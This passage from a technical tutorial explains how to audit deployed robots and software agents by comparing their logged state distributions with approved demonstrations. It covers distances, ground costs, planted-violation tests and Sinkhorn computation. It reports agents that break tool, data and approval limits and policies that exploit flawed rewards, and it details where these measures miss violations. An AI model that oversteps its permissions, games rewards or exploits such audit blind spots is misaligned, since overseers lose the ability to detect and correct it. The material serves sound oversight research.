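where X and X′ are independent draws from the logs, and Y and Y′ from the demonstrations. It is the average similarity within the logs plus the average within the demonstrations, minus twice the average between them. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference in averages over a set of functions that the kernel determines. For some kernels, called characteristic, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

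The Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), with d the distance between two states, is characteristic. Its bandwidth σ sets how far apart two states can be and still count as similar. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common choice for σ, the median distance between pairs of observations. In the warehouse this median is roughly 10 m, which gives an MMD of 0.031 for A and 0.103 for B. With a bandwidth of 1 m, the values are 0.117 and 0.122. As the bandwidth shrinks further, both approach 0.122 because different locations no longer count as similar. A's MMD is not higher than B's at any Gaussian bandwidth.

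| Distance | Deployment A | Deployment B | When the samples share no states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL of deployment from reference | infinite | 0.045 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | infinite | 0.1125 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.036 | 0.010 | ln 2, about 0.693 |
| Hellinger | 0.227 | 0.101 | 1 |
| Wasserstein-1, in metres | 0.5 | 1.5 | depends on how far apart they are |
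| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 10 m | 0.031 | 0.103 | depends on how far apart they are, up to √2 |

### When the logs and the demonstrations don't overlap

Suppose the approved robot always stays in the aisle. One deployed robot always stays in the walkway, 2 m away, and another at the charger, 20 m away. The first five distances in the table are at their maximum for both deployed robots. Wasserstein-1 is 2 m for the walkway robot and 20 m for the charger robot. MMD is 0.20 and 1.31, respectively, with a bandwidth of 10 m, but 1.31 and 1.41 with a bandwidth of 1 m, so a small bandwidth can make MMD nearly the same for both robots.

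This difference is much of the reason people who train agents are interested in optimal transport. Bobrin and colleagues object that imitation methods based on KL and similar divergences need some overlap between the agent's states and the expert's, and ignore the geometry of the state space. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent early in training often visits states the expert never did, and a distance stuck at its maximum gives it almost no indication of how to improve.

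A maximal distance is still a good reason for an auditor, who isn't training anything, to read an episode. But if a hundred episodes all have the maximal distance, the auditor can't use it to decide which to read first.

Continuous measurements cause a worse problem, because a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. On the raw samples, total variation can then be 1 even between two halves of the approved demonstrations. The auditor has to put positions into bins, fit a smooth density, or train a classifier to tell logged states from approved ones. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of their work on correlated proxies, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and used its output to estimate the divergence. Such a network estimates the divergence poorly when there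 is little overlap, because it soon separates the samples perfectly. Wasserstein-1 and MMD can be computed directly from the raw samples, although both then carry sampling error.

### How much extra harm a small distance allows

Two policies with identical occupancies do the same average harm, and two of these distances extend that guarantee to occupancies that are merely close. Suppose a step in state s does harm h(s), on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in average harm per step between the deployment and the reference is at most their total variation. The proof takes one line:

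$$\sum_s h(s)\,(p(s)-q(s))=\sum_s\left(h(s)-\tfrac12\right)(p(s)-q(s))\le\tfrac12\sum_s|p(s)-q(s)|=\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

Subtracting ½ from h doesn't change the sum, because p and q each add up to 1 and so their differences add up to 0. The inequality holds because h(s) − ½ lies between −½ and ½. Swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction.

No limit below 0.10 would hold for every possible harm. If a step in the walkway does harm 1 and a step anywhere else does none, A's average harm is exactly 0.10 above the reference's. The limit for B is also 0.10, although B's average harm in this example equals the reference's.

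However, a guarantee about averages can still allow serious harm. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a total variation of 0.10 allows up to 100 extra units of harm. Even a total variation of 0.001 allows one step of the worst possible kind in every such episode, which could be a collision with a person.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a matching result for reward, but they define total variation without the factor ½, so both deployments are 0.20 from the reference on their scale. They also do not subtract ½, so their limit on the difference in average reward is 0.20, compared with 0.10 from the argument above. Anyone who borrows a threshold from their paper should check which convention it uses.

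The second guarantee applies when harm changes gradually. Suppose that moving from one state to another can change the harm by at most L times the ground cost between them, or |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L c(x,y). Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. Then the difference in average harm is at most L times W₁. For any transport plan Γ,

$$\sum_x h(x)\,p(x)-\sum_y h(y)\,q(y)=\sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,\bigl(h(x)-h(y)\bigr)\le L\sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y).$$

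The equality holds because the plan's rows add up to p and its columns to q. For the optimal plan, the right-hand side is L × W₁. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a theorem that Zhu and colleagues set out, implies that some function with constant L reaches this bound.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on L. If harm never rises by more than 0.05 per metre, the limits are 0.025 for A and 0.075 for B, both tighter than the 0.10 from total variation. But if the aisle has harm 0 and the walkway, 2 m away, has harm 1, then L is at least 0.5 per metre, and the limits are at least 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. These are still correct, but looser than the total variation limit. Harm in a warehouse often changes this sharply, for example at a painted line on the floor or a door that people come through. When both guarantees apply, the auditor can use the smaller limit.

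KL gives a limit indirectly through Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For B, this limit is about 0.15, and the true total variation is 0.10. For A, the KL divergence of deployment from reference is infinite, so it gives no useful limit. But total variation is the same in both directions, so the auditor can use the reverse divergence of 0.107 instead and get a limit of about 0.23.

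### What chi-squared adds when the logs contain reward

The later version of Laidlaw and colleagues' work has a theorem that combines a distance with the logged reward. Let r be the correlation between the logged reward and the true one under the approved policy. Measure each reward's change from the approved policy to the deployed one in standard deviations under the approved policy. If r is positive and the deployed policy visits nothing that the approved policy never visits,

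$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{logged}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For B, with r = 0.8, the square root is about 0.20, so if the average logged reward has risen by more than 0.20 standard deviations, the true reward has risen too. A distance alone could not support this conclusion, and it applies to agents that have improved on their demonstrations. But the auditor would have to know r, which usually requires already knowing something about the true reward. The theorem also doesn't apply to A, because the approved robots never entered the walkway.

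Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL divergence as training penalties in four environments. With state-action occupancies, chi-squared gave a higher median true reward than KL in all four. With states alone, chi-squared did better in a small grid world (9.07 against 7.07) and the diabetes simulator, but KL did better in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The evidence for preferring chi-squared in an audit of states is therefore weak.

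### When states are enough

The guarantees hold for state-action occupancies as well, with harm h(s,a) in place of h(s). If harm depends only on the state, the actions drop out:

$$\sum_{s,a}h(s)\,\rho(s,a)=\sum_s h(s)\,\rho(s).$$

It may take some care to define the state so that harm depends only on the states visited. Hard braking is an action, but if the state includes acceleration, the braking shows up in the next recorded state, and harm can depend on that state. If the state records only which folder is open, an agent can do harm by sending a confidential file to the wrong address without changing the state.

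Summing state-action occupancies over actions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, and may reduce it because differences within a state can cancel. The distance between state-action occupancies is therefore at least as large as the distance between state occupancies.

### Why action distributions give no comparable guarantee

A small difference in actions can produce a much larger difference in states, as happened with the warehouse's side passage. Proposition 3.1 in the first version of Laidlaw and colleagues' paper gives the extreme case. However small a difference in action distributions the auditor allows, there is an environment in which a policy within that limit loses almost all the reward, while reaching the best policy requires an arbitrarily large difference.

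Their proof needs only two states, the charger and the floor. The robot starts at the charger and can "wait" or "go". Waiting keeps it there and earns 0. Going earns 1 and moves it to the floor permanently. On the floor, "go" earns 1 per step and "wait" earns slightly less, 1 − δ/2, where δ is a small number.

1. At the charger, the approved policy goes with probability 1 − e^(−c₁) at each step, where c₁ is another small number. The deployed policy always waits, so its KL divergence from the approved action distribution is exactly c₁.
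2. The deployed robot never leaves and earns nothing. The approved robot leaves sooner or later. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the time spent waiting hardly matters, and it earns at least 1 − δ out of a possible 1.
3. The best policy always goes. On the floor, the approved policy goes with probability e^(−c₂/γ), where γ is the discount factor and c₂ is as large as one likes. The best policy's average KL divergence from it is therefore at least c₂.

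With c₁ = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and c₂ = 10, the approved robot leaves the charger with a probability of about 1 per cent at each step and earns about 0.905. The action divergence is 0.01 for the useless robot, which never leaves, and about 10 for the best possible robot. An auditor who scored robots by this number would rate the best one about a thousand times as suspicious as the useless one.

Comparing state occupancies gives a much more sensible result. The approved robot spends about 5 per cent of its discounted time at the charger, while the useless robot spends all of its time there and the best robot spends almost none. The total variation distance from the approved policy is about 0.95 for the useless robot and 0.05 for the best one.

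But state-action occupancies don't separate the best robot from the useless one in this example. The best robot chooses "go" on the floor, where the approved one nearly always chooses "wait", so its distance is almost 1, compared with 0.95 for the useless robot. The total variation guarantee still holds, but it only limits the harm possible when the distance is small, and a large distance may come from actions that hardly matter.

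Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar reversal in a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and a flawed reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. The policy that exploited the sprinkler was closer to the safe policy than the desired policy was when measured by KL divergence between action distributions, but farther when measured by total variation between state-action occupancies. A later version of the paper proves that almost any penalty on action distributions has the same weakness.

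Agents that act only once are an exception. If a chatbot gives one reply to a prompt and stops, its policy does not affect which states it meets, so comparing its replies to each prompt amounts to comparing state-action occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early reply affects what the model sees next.

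### Which distance suits which audit

| What the auditor has or wants | Distance | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| States that are just labels, such as the names of software tools | Total variation | A move to a dangerous state counts the same as a move to a harmless one |
| An alarm for any state absent from the demonstrations | KL of deployment from reference, or simply a list of the new states | Harmless new states also give infinity, and smoothing makes the value depend on an invented share |
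| An alarm for approved behaviour that has stopped | KL of reference from deployment | States that were only ever in the logs may add little |
| A finite score in which new states count heavily | Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger | The score reflects novelty, which may have nothing to do with danger |
| A logged reward with a known correlation to the true one | Chi-squared | The guarantee is void if the logs contain any new state |
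| Continuous measurements, with harm that changes gradually | Wasserstein-1 | A short move into a dangerous place counts for little unless the ground cost makes it expensive |
| Many continuous measurements, and only the question of whether anything has changed | MMD | The value depends on the bandwidth and has no physical unit |
| Harm that depends on the action | Total variation or Wasserstein-1 on state-action pairs | The logs and the demonstrations must both include actions |

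## Describing states and setting the ground cost

Optimal transport ranked the ageing battery above the robots among pedestrians because the ground cost was based on distance in metres, and the walkway is only two metres from the aisle. The auditor sets the values in the ground cost, and they are the only information about the building that the calculation uses.

Suppose the auditor sets the walkway 50 m from every other location and leaves the other distances unchanged. The robot in deployment A spends 0.10 of its time in the walkway, and that share must now move 50 m, so A's distance is 0.10 × 50 = 5.0. Deployment B never uses the walkway, so its distance is still 1.5. This reverses the ranking, as would any walkway distance above 15 m.

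Both calculations use the same logs and algorithm. Knowledge about safety enters through the ground cost, and a better transport algorithm can't make up for a bad ground cost. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that, for training agents, the usefulness of optimal transport depends mainly on the ground cost and the features behind it. They also cite experiments by Dong and co-authors (2026) in which some gains from labelling runs with rewards did not require an optimal transport plan.

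The new ground cost also gives tighter limits on extra harm. If a step in the walkway does harm 1 and any other step does none, harm changes by at most 1/50 = 0.02 per unit of the new cost. The limits are then 0.02 × 5.0 = 0.10 for A and 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 for B, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 when the cost was in metres. A's new limit equals the extra harm it actually does.

### How high to set a surcharge

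A more general way to reprice is to keep the ordinary distance d and add a surcharge λ for moving between marked and unmarked states:

$$c(x,y)=d(x,y)+\lambda\,|u(x)-u(y)|,$$

where u is 1 in a marked state, such as the walkway, and 0 elsewhere. Let p(U) and q(U) be the shares of time that the logs and the demonstrations spend in marked states. Any transport plan has to move the difference between them across the boundary and pay λ for each unit, so

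$$W_1(p,q)\ge\lambda\,|p(U)-q(U)|.$$

This helps the auditor choose λ. Suppose approved deliveries last 200 steps, never enter the walkway, and lie at most 1.2 m from the reference. One step in the walkway is 1/200 of an episode, so λ has to exceed 1.2 × 200 = 240 m for that step alone to put the episode farther from the reference than every approved one. With λ that large, however, an episode in which the robot clips the edge of the walkway because of a positioning error will also go to the top of the reading list.

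The penalty λ also applies in both directions. If the approved robots spent a tenth of their time in the walkway and the deployed ones never went there, the distance would be as large as in the reverse case, although the change is probably an improvement. The auditor can avoid this by adding λ only when the logged state is marked and the reference state is not. The ground cost then depends on the direction of the move, so the total is no longer a Wasserstein distance, but standard software can still compute it.

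The ground cost can't distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one if the state description merges them. Suppose the robot reports only its zone, and the aisle zone includes the walkway. Then A spends 0.65 of its time in the aisle zone and 0.25 in the bay, and its distance from the reference is 0.5 m regardless of the ground cost the auditor would assign to the walkway.

### Testing a cost with planted violations

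The auditor can test a ground cost before reading any real logs. The auditor copies approved episodes that are not in the reference, edits each copy to contain a known violation, and measures how far the original and the edited copy are from the reference. The edited copy should be further away than the original, by more than approved episodes usually differ among themselves.

The auditor should also make harmless edits, such as a different shelf or a dimmer light, and check that they increase the distance less than harmful edits do. Otherwise a cost that reacts strongly to every change would pass. All the edits need to be physically consistent. If the auditor raises a robot's speed for five steps without changing its position, the test may detect only the mismatch between speed and position.

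### Costs for physical agents

The simplest cost is the straight-line distance between the recorded numbers, but it depends heavily on their units. Suppose a state contains speed in metres per second and battery charge in per cent. Passing a worker at 2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s then has a cost of 1.5, while having 50 per cent charge instead of 90 has a cost of 40. It is better to divide each variable by a difference that a safety engineer would care about. With 0.5 m/s for speed and 20 points for charge, the same two changes have costs of 3 and 2. Compass headings also need care, because 359° and 1° are 2 degrees apart, not 358.

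Even after scaling, the ground cost of driving fast is the same in an empty aisle as beside a worker. The auditor can fix this by adding a variable that combines speed and distance, such as speed divided by the distance to the nearest person. Speeding up from 0.5 to 2 m/s raises this variable by 1.5 per second at 1 m from a worker, but by only 0.075 per second at 20 m. A good planted violation is a faster pass near a person, and the matching harmless edit is the same increase in speed in an empty aisle.

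**Whitening** rescales the variables automatically. It divides by the spread of each variable in the demonstrations and removes the correlations between them, which gives the distance

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrations, the table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair varies together. This works well for broken habits. Suppose approved robots drive fast when people are far away and slowly when they are close, so that speed and clearance have a correlation of 0.9. Going one standard deviation faster with one more standard deviation of clearance costs about 1.0 after whitening. Going one faster with one less clearance costs about 4.5. Without the correlation, both would cost 1.4.

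How much a variable varied in the demonstrations is a poor guide to how much it matters. If speed had a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s, the fast pass beside the worker has a ground cost of about 1.9. If motor temperature had a standard deviation of half a degree, a day when the motors run three degrees warmer has a ground cost of 6. Variables that never changed are a worse problem. A flag that shows whether someone has switched off the safety scanner would be constant in good demonstrations, so its standard deviation would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Analysts often drop constant columns when they clean data, which here would delete perhaps the most important variable in the log. They can quickly detect this mistake by switching the flag on in a few copied episodes.

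**Path distance** is the length of the shortest route between two places. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it for navigation, and for robot arms they suggest a distance based on how the joints move. Two robots on either side of a storage rack may be 1 m apart in a straight line but 30 m apart by path distance. The path distance between the walkway and the aisle is still only 2 m, because nothing stands between them.

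The ground cost also depends on the map used to find the shortest routes. If the auditor builds that map from where the deployed robots have driven, it will include any forbidden shortcut they took, such as one through a fire door. The shortcut then shortens the routes and lowers the ground cost of using it. To test for this, the auditor can plant episodes that use the shortcut, compute the map with and without them, and check that the ground costs do not change.

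Path length can also be learned. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Bobrin and colleagues in which a network turns each state into a list of numbers, and the squared distance between two lists estimates how many steps it takes to get from one state to the other. This handles noisy measurements well, but it can assign a small distance to a serious change, since a robot arm holding a glass is only one step away from having dropped it. The estimate is also the same in both directions, even though a broken glass can't be restored. Dropped objects and collisions are therefore good violations to plant when testing the audit.

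**Learned embeddings** are lists of numbers that a trained model produces to represent its inputs. Auditors need something like them for camera images, because comparing pixels would mostly measure differences in lighting. Two embeddings are commonly compared by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest cosine distance as a starting point for labelling recorded runs with rewards, but not as a proven best choice.

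Cosine distance ignores length. The embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 6) point the same way, so the distance between them is zero, even if length encodes how fast something is approaching. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, which says that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The distance between vectors at 0° and 90° is 1, but going through 45° gives a total of about 0.59. With cosine distance as the ground cost, the transport total therefore isn't strictly a Wasserstein distance.

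The choice of embedding network matters more than the formula for the ground cost. Yu and colleagues take embeddings from the robot's own policy, which is convenient because it is already trained on the task. But if the policy gives a worker and a pillar nearly the same embedding, that weakness could both cause an accident and keep the audit from detecting it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that embeddings may work less well when inputs shift away from earlier ones. To test a network, the auditor can add a person to frames from approved runs and compare the resulting change in the embedding with the change from switching on a lamp.

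### Costs that use a value function

Two states can look alike and lead to very different outcomes. A cost can take this into account with a value function, which estimates the long-run reward that follows from a state or an action. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose a cost of this kind and call the result the Bellman-Wasserstein distance. For a logged action a and a random action a′ in the same state s, the cost is

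$$c\big((s,a),(s,a')\big)=Q(s,a')-\lVert a'-a\rVert^2,$$

where Q is the estimated long-run reward from taking a′ once and then acting as the policy behind the data would.

The Bellman-Wasserstein distance isn't a distance in the usual sense, since two identical actions cost Q instead of zero. It also compares the data with random behaviour, not approved behaviour. Asadulaev and colleagues used it to estimate how useful a dataset would be for training, without training anything. On data from a simulated running robot, the measure rose from 0.006 for random behaviour to 469 for medium-quality behaviour and 1,186 for expert behaviour. The average score of seven training algorithms on the same data rose from 15 to 45 to 80. The measure didn't always rank datasets correctly. For a simulated hopping robot, one dataset led to better training scores than another (76 against 62) but had a lower Bellman-Wasserstein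 distance (238 against 306).

These experiments are about the quality of training data, not safety. Reusing their ground cost in an audit would be risky because Q is learned from the logged reward. When the traffic controller in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* parked cars on the on-ramp, its logged reward went up, so a value function learned from that reward would assign the parking a high value.

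The auditor could instead use a value function for harm, such as the estimated chance V of a collision in the next ten seconds, and set the ground cost to |V(x) − V(y)|. The cost between a calm state and one just before a crash would then be high even if the robot had hardly moved. However, any two states with the same estimate would count as identical, and the auditor would need examples of harm to learn V, perhaps from a simulator. To test any value-based cost, the auditor should plant a violation that earns extra logged reward, since the cost is most likely to fail on such violations.

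### Turning a tool log into states

A language-model agent that works through software tools has no position or speed. Its log lists the tools it called, what it passed to them and what came back. To turn this into states, the auditor can keep a record with five fields and update it at every step:

- the tool called, such as "send e-mail" or "publish page"
- the resource touched, described by its relation to the task, such as "this customer's order" or "another customer's order", because a raw order number is new in every episode
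- the permissions held at that moment
- the approvals given so far
- the kinds of sensitive data already read, a list that grows and never shrinks

The permissions, approvals and data already read carry over from earlier steps. If an agent reads salary data at step 2 and sends an e-mail at step 9, the state at step 9 still includes the salary data. Without these fields, step 9 would look the same as any other step in which the agent sends an e-mail.

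HarnessAudit, the framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), shows what such a log can contain. The log records each tool call with the time, the agent and its role, the arguments and the result, and each message with its sender, recipient and content. It also records decisions about access. HarnessAudit converts logs from three agent products into this format. The agents can't see the rules or checks that the auditor will apply afterwards.

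An auditor who recorded only tool names would miss many violations, such as an allowed tool used on the wrong customer's record. The benchmark built on HarnessAudit has 210 tasks and 3,094 rules on resource scope, and 1,511 of those rules concern this kind of mismatched resource. When several agents worked together, most information-flow violations were leaks of sensitive content rather than messages to a forbidden recipient. The auditor should therefore keep a separate list of the data each agent has already read.

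In the benchmark, people also sorted the tools for each role in a task as required, forbidden or unnecessary. Liu and colleagues subtract 0.30 from a run's safety score for each use of a forbidden tool and 0.15 for each use of an unnecessary one. An auditor could use the same ratio in a ground cost, although a forbidden payment should probably be penalized more than twice as heavily as a pointless search.

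### One log, described in two ways

In a short example log, an agent publishes a promotion in an online shop. One alternative run has a harmless change, and another has a violation.

| Step | Approved run | Harmless change | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open product workspace | open product workspace | open product workspace |
| 2 | stage spring sale update | stage winter clearance update | stage spring sale update |
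| 3 | check review status approved | check review status approved | check review status pending |
| 4 | publish product update | publish product update | publish product update |

The auditor can treat each line as text and use a simple embedding that counts how often each word appears, with cosine distance to compare the counts. In the harmless run, "Stage winter clearance update" shares two of its four words with the approved line, so the distance is 0.5. In the violation, "Check review status pending" shares three of four, so the distance is 0.25. Each step is a quarter of the episode and the other steps match exactly, so the transport distance is 0.5/4 = 0.125 for the harmless run and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 for the violation.

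The harmless run is twice as far away because the sale has a different name. A trained text encoder would give different numbers, but it might well put "approved" and "pending" close together, since both describe the progress of a review. Another problem is that the agent breaks the rule at step 4, where the text is identical in all three runs.

With structured states, the harmless run has a distance of zero, because both sales are promotional updates by the same agent with the same approval. In the violation, the approval field is "pending" at steps 3 and 4. Suppose the auditor sets the ground cost at 1 for each field that differs, plus 20 if exactly one of the two states is a publication without the required approval. Step 3 then has a cost of 1 and step 4 has a cost of 21, so the distance is 22/4 = 5.5.

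The structured version also misses some differences. If the agent published a banner with the wrong price, none of the five fields would change, but a text comparison would at least detect the new number. The auditor can add the two costs together, giving the text cost a small weight.

### Evidence from LatentRiskBench

The violation in this log is modeled on a case in *LatentRiskBench*, which tests whether a checker can find risks that depend on earlier steps. The benchmark pairs each of 100 risky runs with a harmless run that ends in the same action. The risk comes from a missing approval, a wrong destination, drift from the user's request, or ordinary facts that become sensitive when combined.

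A language model given only the final action and the company's policies flagged 9 of the 100 risky runs. When it was also given the earlier steps and the surrounding records, and had to reconstruct the state first, it flagged 96 and passed 94 per cent of their harmless twins. Access to the earlier steps was not enough by itself, since a rule-based guardrail that read them without reconstructing the state still let through 92 per cent of the risky actions.

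Besides ST-WebAgentBench, *LatentRiskBench* sorts six other earlier benchmarks, and its own cases, by where the decisive evidence appears:

| Benchmark | Total | Only in the reconstructed state | In a pattern across steps | In the action | In a step's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 301 | 42 | 7 | 35 | 217 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 3,057 | 30 | 577 | 2,235 | 215 |
| AgentDojo | 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
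| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,054 |
| ASB | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| AgentHarm | 176 | 0 | 28 | 148 | 0 |
| WASP | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| LatentRiskBench, general | 154 | 100 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| LatentRiskBench, online shop | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the seven earlier benchmarks, only 73 of 5,036 entries (about 1.4 per cent) need a reconstructed state. That could mean such risks are rare, or that people who build benchmarks tend to write risks that are easy to see. We can't tell which from the 9 and the 96, because the researchers deliberately wrote cases in which the final action looks innocent. They say the gap is not an estimate of how common such risks are.

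They also checked four weeks of logs from a real marketing agent at an online retailer. The agent completed 92 per cent of its tasks, and only 8 per cent of outcomes broke a policy. Yet the unresolved-risk measure, which counts proposed actions that would break a policy given the state at that point, was 61 per cent. In one example, a draft that had come to include internal pricing was about to be sent to an outside platform. A flagged action counted only if replaying it in a sandbox produced a violation. Checking cost about $0.0028 per action, or $2,800 per million, so an auditor could afford to reconstruct states for quite large logs.

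These results support including approvals, destinations and accumulated data in the state, but they don't show that a distance would find the same violations. The checker in *LatentRiskBench* compares each state with written policies, whereas a distance is most useful for departures that nobody thought to write a policy about.

### How much detail to include

Adding a field to the state description makes each state more informative but leaves fewer demonstrations of each state. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this effect on a multinational company's purchasing log with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. They treated the log as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The action is the next recorded activity, such as "record invoice receipt".

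Their measure of thin evidence is the share of steps whose state-action pair occurs fewer than τ times:

$$B(\tau)=\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{N(s,a)<\tau\},$$

where N(s,a) is the number of times the pair occurs in the log and d̂(s,a) is its share of all steps.

| What the state includes | States | State-action pairs | Share of steps in pairs seen fewer than 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
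| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 3.2% |
| Also item type and whether the invoice needs a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 6.8% |
| Also value of the order and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 12.5% |

If 1.6 million events leave an eighth of the steps in pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples, an auditor with a few hundred demonstrations will have far fewer examples per pair. Total variation counts every unseen combination as completely new. A ground cost can place approving a high-value order close to approving a very-high-value one, so the auditor can keep the detail without treating every new combination as an alarm. Fields unrelated to safety still add noise, so each field should help detect some violation.

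Pal and Bhattacharya measure whether an agent's actions have precedent, not whether they are safe. Their log comes from people and ordinary business software, and their simulated agent picks the most common next activity in each state. They count a step as correct if it matches what happened in the historical case, so a fraud that staff had committed often enough would count as well supported.

### Do distances over agents' logs measure safety?

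*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model agent using a distance between sets of steps. It passes each state and action through a text encoder, so that two ways of asking who the US president is end up close together. It then uses the Wasserstein distance to compare all of the agent's steps with the steps from successful runs. The same calculation scores each step by how typical it is of success, and the agent is trained on that score. In one version, the successful runs are a fixed set collected in advance, which makes the method very similar to an audit against demonstrations.

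But those runs are in the reference because they succeeded, not because anyone approved them. When Liu and colleagues tested systems in HarnessAudit, those that completed more of their tasks tended to respect fewer of the limits on tools, data and messages. In one shared setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for staying within limits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. An auditor who used successful runs as the reference could therefore end up measuring how far an agent is from behaviour that breaks these limits.

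The distance Jiang and colleagues use therefore measures closeness to success, and the comparison of runs in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* measures drift, meaning any change in behaviour, good or bad. *LatentRiskBench* and HarnessAudit measure safety, but by checking rules rather than comparing distributions. None of the four provides a distance already tested as a measure of safety, so planted violations matter even more for software agents than for robots.

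*LatentRiskBench* has a good method for making pairs of workflows that end in the same action when only one of them is allowed to take it. It starts from a workflow that follows the rules and picks one variable, such as an approval, that decides whether the last action is allowed. It then edits the earlier steps so that this variable breaks the rule, and leaves the last action unchanged. Finally, it checks that rewording or reordering the steps doesn't change the verdict as long as the state stays the same.

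A distance passes both checks if the edited run moves away from the reference and the reworded run hardly moves. The word-count distance in the promotion example fails, since renaming the sale moved the run twice as far as skipping the approval. If a distance fails, the auditor should change it before reading the real logs, because anyone who adjusts it after seeing which runs it flags can produce almost any result.

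## Computing optimal transport from logged samples

Once a ground cost passes its planted-violation tests, the auditor can compute the distance on real logs. The auditor can easily find the optimal plan by hand for four warehouse locations, but needs an algorithm when a delivery and a demonstration have 1,000 steps each, because they allow a million different moves.

The calculation has three inputs. The cost matrix C has one row for each logged state and one column for each reference state, and its entry C_ij is the ground cost between logged state i and reference state j. The weights a_i are the logged states' shares of time, and the weights b_j are the reference states' shares. For raw steps, every logged state has weight 1/n and every reference state 1/m, where n and m are the numbers of steps. The output is the transport plan Γ that solves

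$$\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\Gamma_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}=b_j.$$

### The exact answer

This is a linear program, because the total and the constraints involve only weighted sums of the unknowns. A standard solver, the network simplex method, starts with any plan that meets the constraints and keeps swapping moves to lower the total until no swap can lower it further. Some optimal plan always has at most n + m − 1 moves, so at most 1,999 of the million entries need to be above zero.

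Zhu and colleagues give the running time as O(N³ log N) for N states on each side, so ten times as many states take over a thousand times as long. Current software can usually solve a 1,000-by-1,000 problem in seconds, which is fast enough for comparing single episodes, but it is far too slow for a month of pooled logs. A newer method, HiRef, reportedly runs in nearly linear time, but it needs two samples of equal size and a cost matrix that factors into much smaller ones.

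### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, gave up some exactness for speed. He added a term to the total that favours plans with their mass spread out. In the form Zhu and colleagues use, the new problem is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(a,b)=\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\Gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\,\|\,a\otimes b),$$

under the same constraints. Here a ⊗ b is the plan that sends mass from each logged state to all the reference states in proportion to their weights, ignoring cost. A larger ε pulls the solution towards that plan. The algorithm goes like this:

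1. Compute the kernel K = exp(−C/ε), entry by entry. Free moves get a 1 and expensive ones get almost 0.
2. Set every v_j to 1.
3. Rescale the rows with u_i = a_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j. The row sums of u_i K_ij v_j are now right, but the column sums may be wrong.
4. Rescale the columns with v_j = b_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i. This fixes the columns and upsets the rows, usually by less than before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the row sums are close enough.
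6. Read off the plan Γ_ij = u_i K_ij v_j and add up C_ij Γ_ij.

Suppose a robot has only two states, "aisle" and "bay". The logs have weights (0.5, 0.5) and the reference has (0.8, 0.2). The transport cost is 0 for staying put and 1 for switching, and ε is 0.5. The kernel then has 1 on its diagonal and e⁻², about 0.135, off it. After one round, the aisle row sums to 0.729 instead of 0.5. Over the next four rounds, the sum falls to 0.597, 0.527, 0.506 and 0.501.

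| | Aisle to aisle | Aisle to bay | Bay to aisle | Bay to bay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact plan | 0.500 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Sinkhorn plan | 0.494 | 0.006 | 0.306 | 0.194 | 0.3115 |

The Sinkhorn plan moves a little mass from the aisle to the bay and the same amount back. These moves are unnecessary and add about 4 per cent to the transport cost, but they make the plan more spread out.

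Each round takes time proportional to the number of entries in the cost matrix. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that, for a given accuracy, the total time is also nearly proportional to the number of entries. The time bound that Zhu and colleagues quote grows with the square of the largest ground cost and the inverse square of the permitted error. Adding a 240 m surcharge to a walkway in a 20 m building therefore multiplies the bound by more than 100, although the actual slowdown may be much smaller. Memory can run out first, since 100,000 states on each side need a matrix of about 80 gigabytes.

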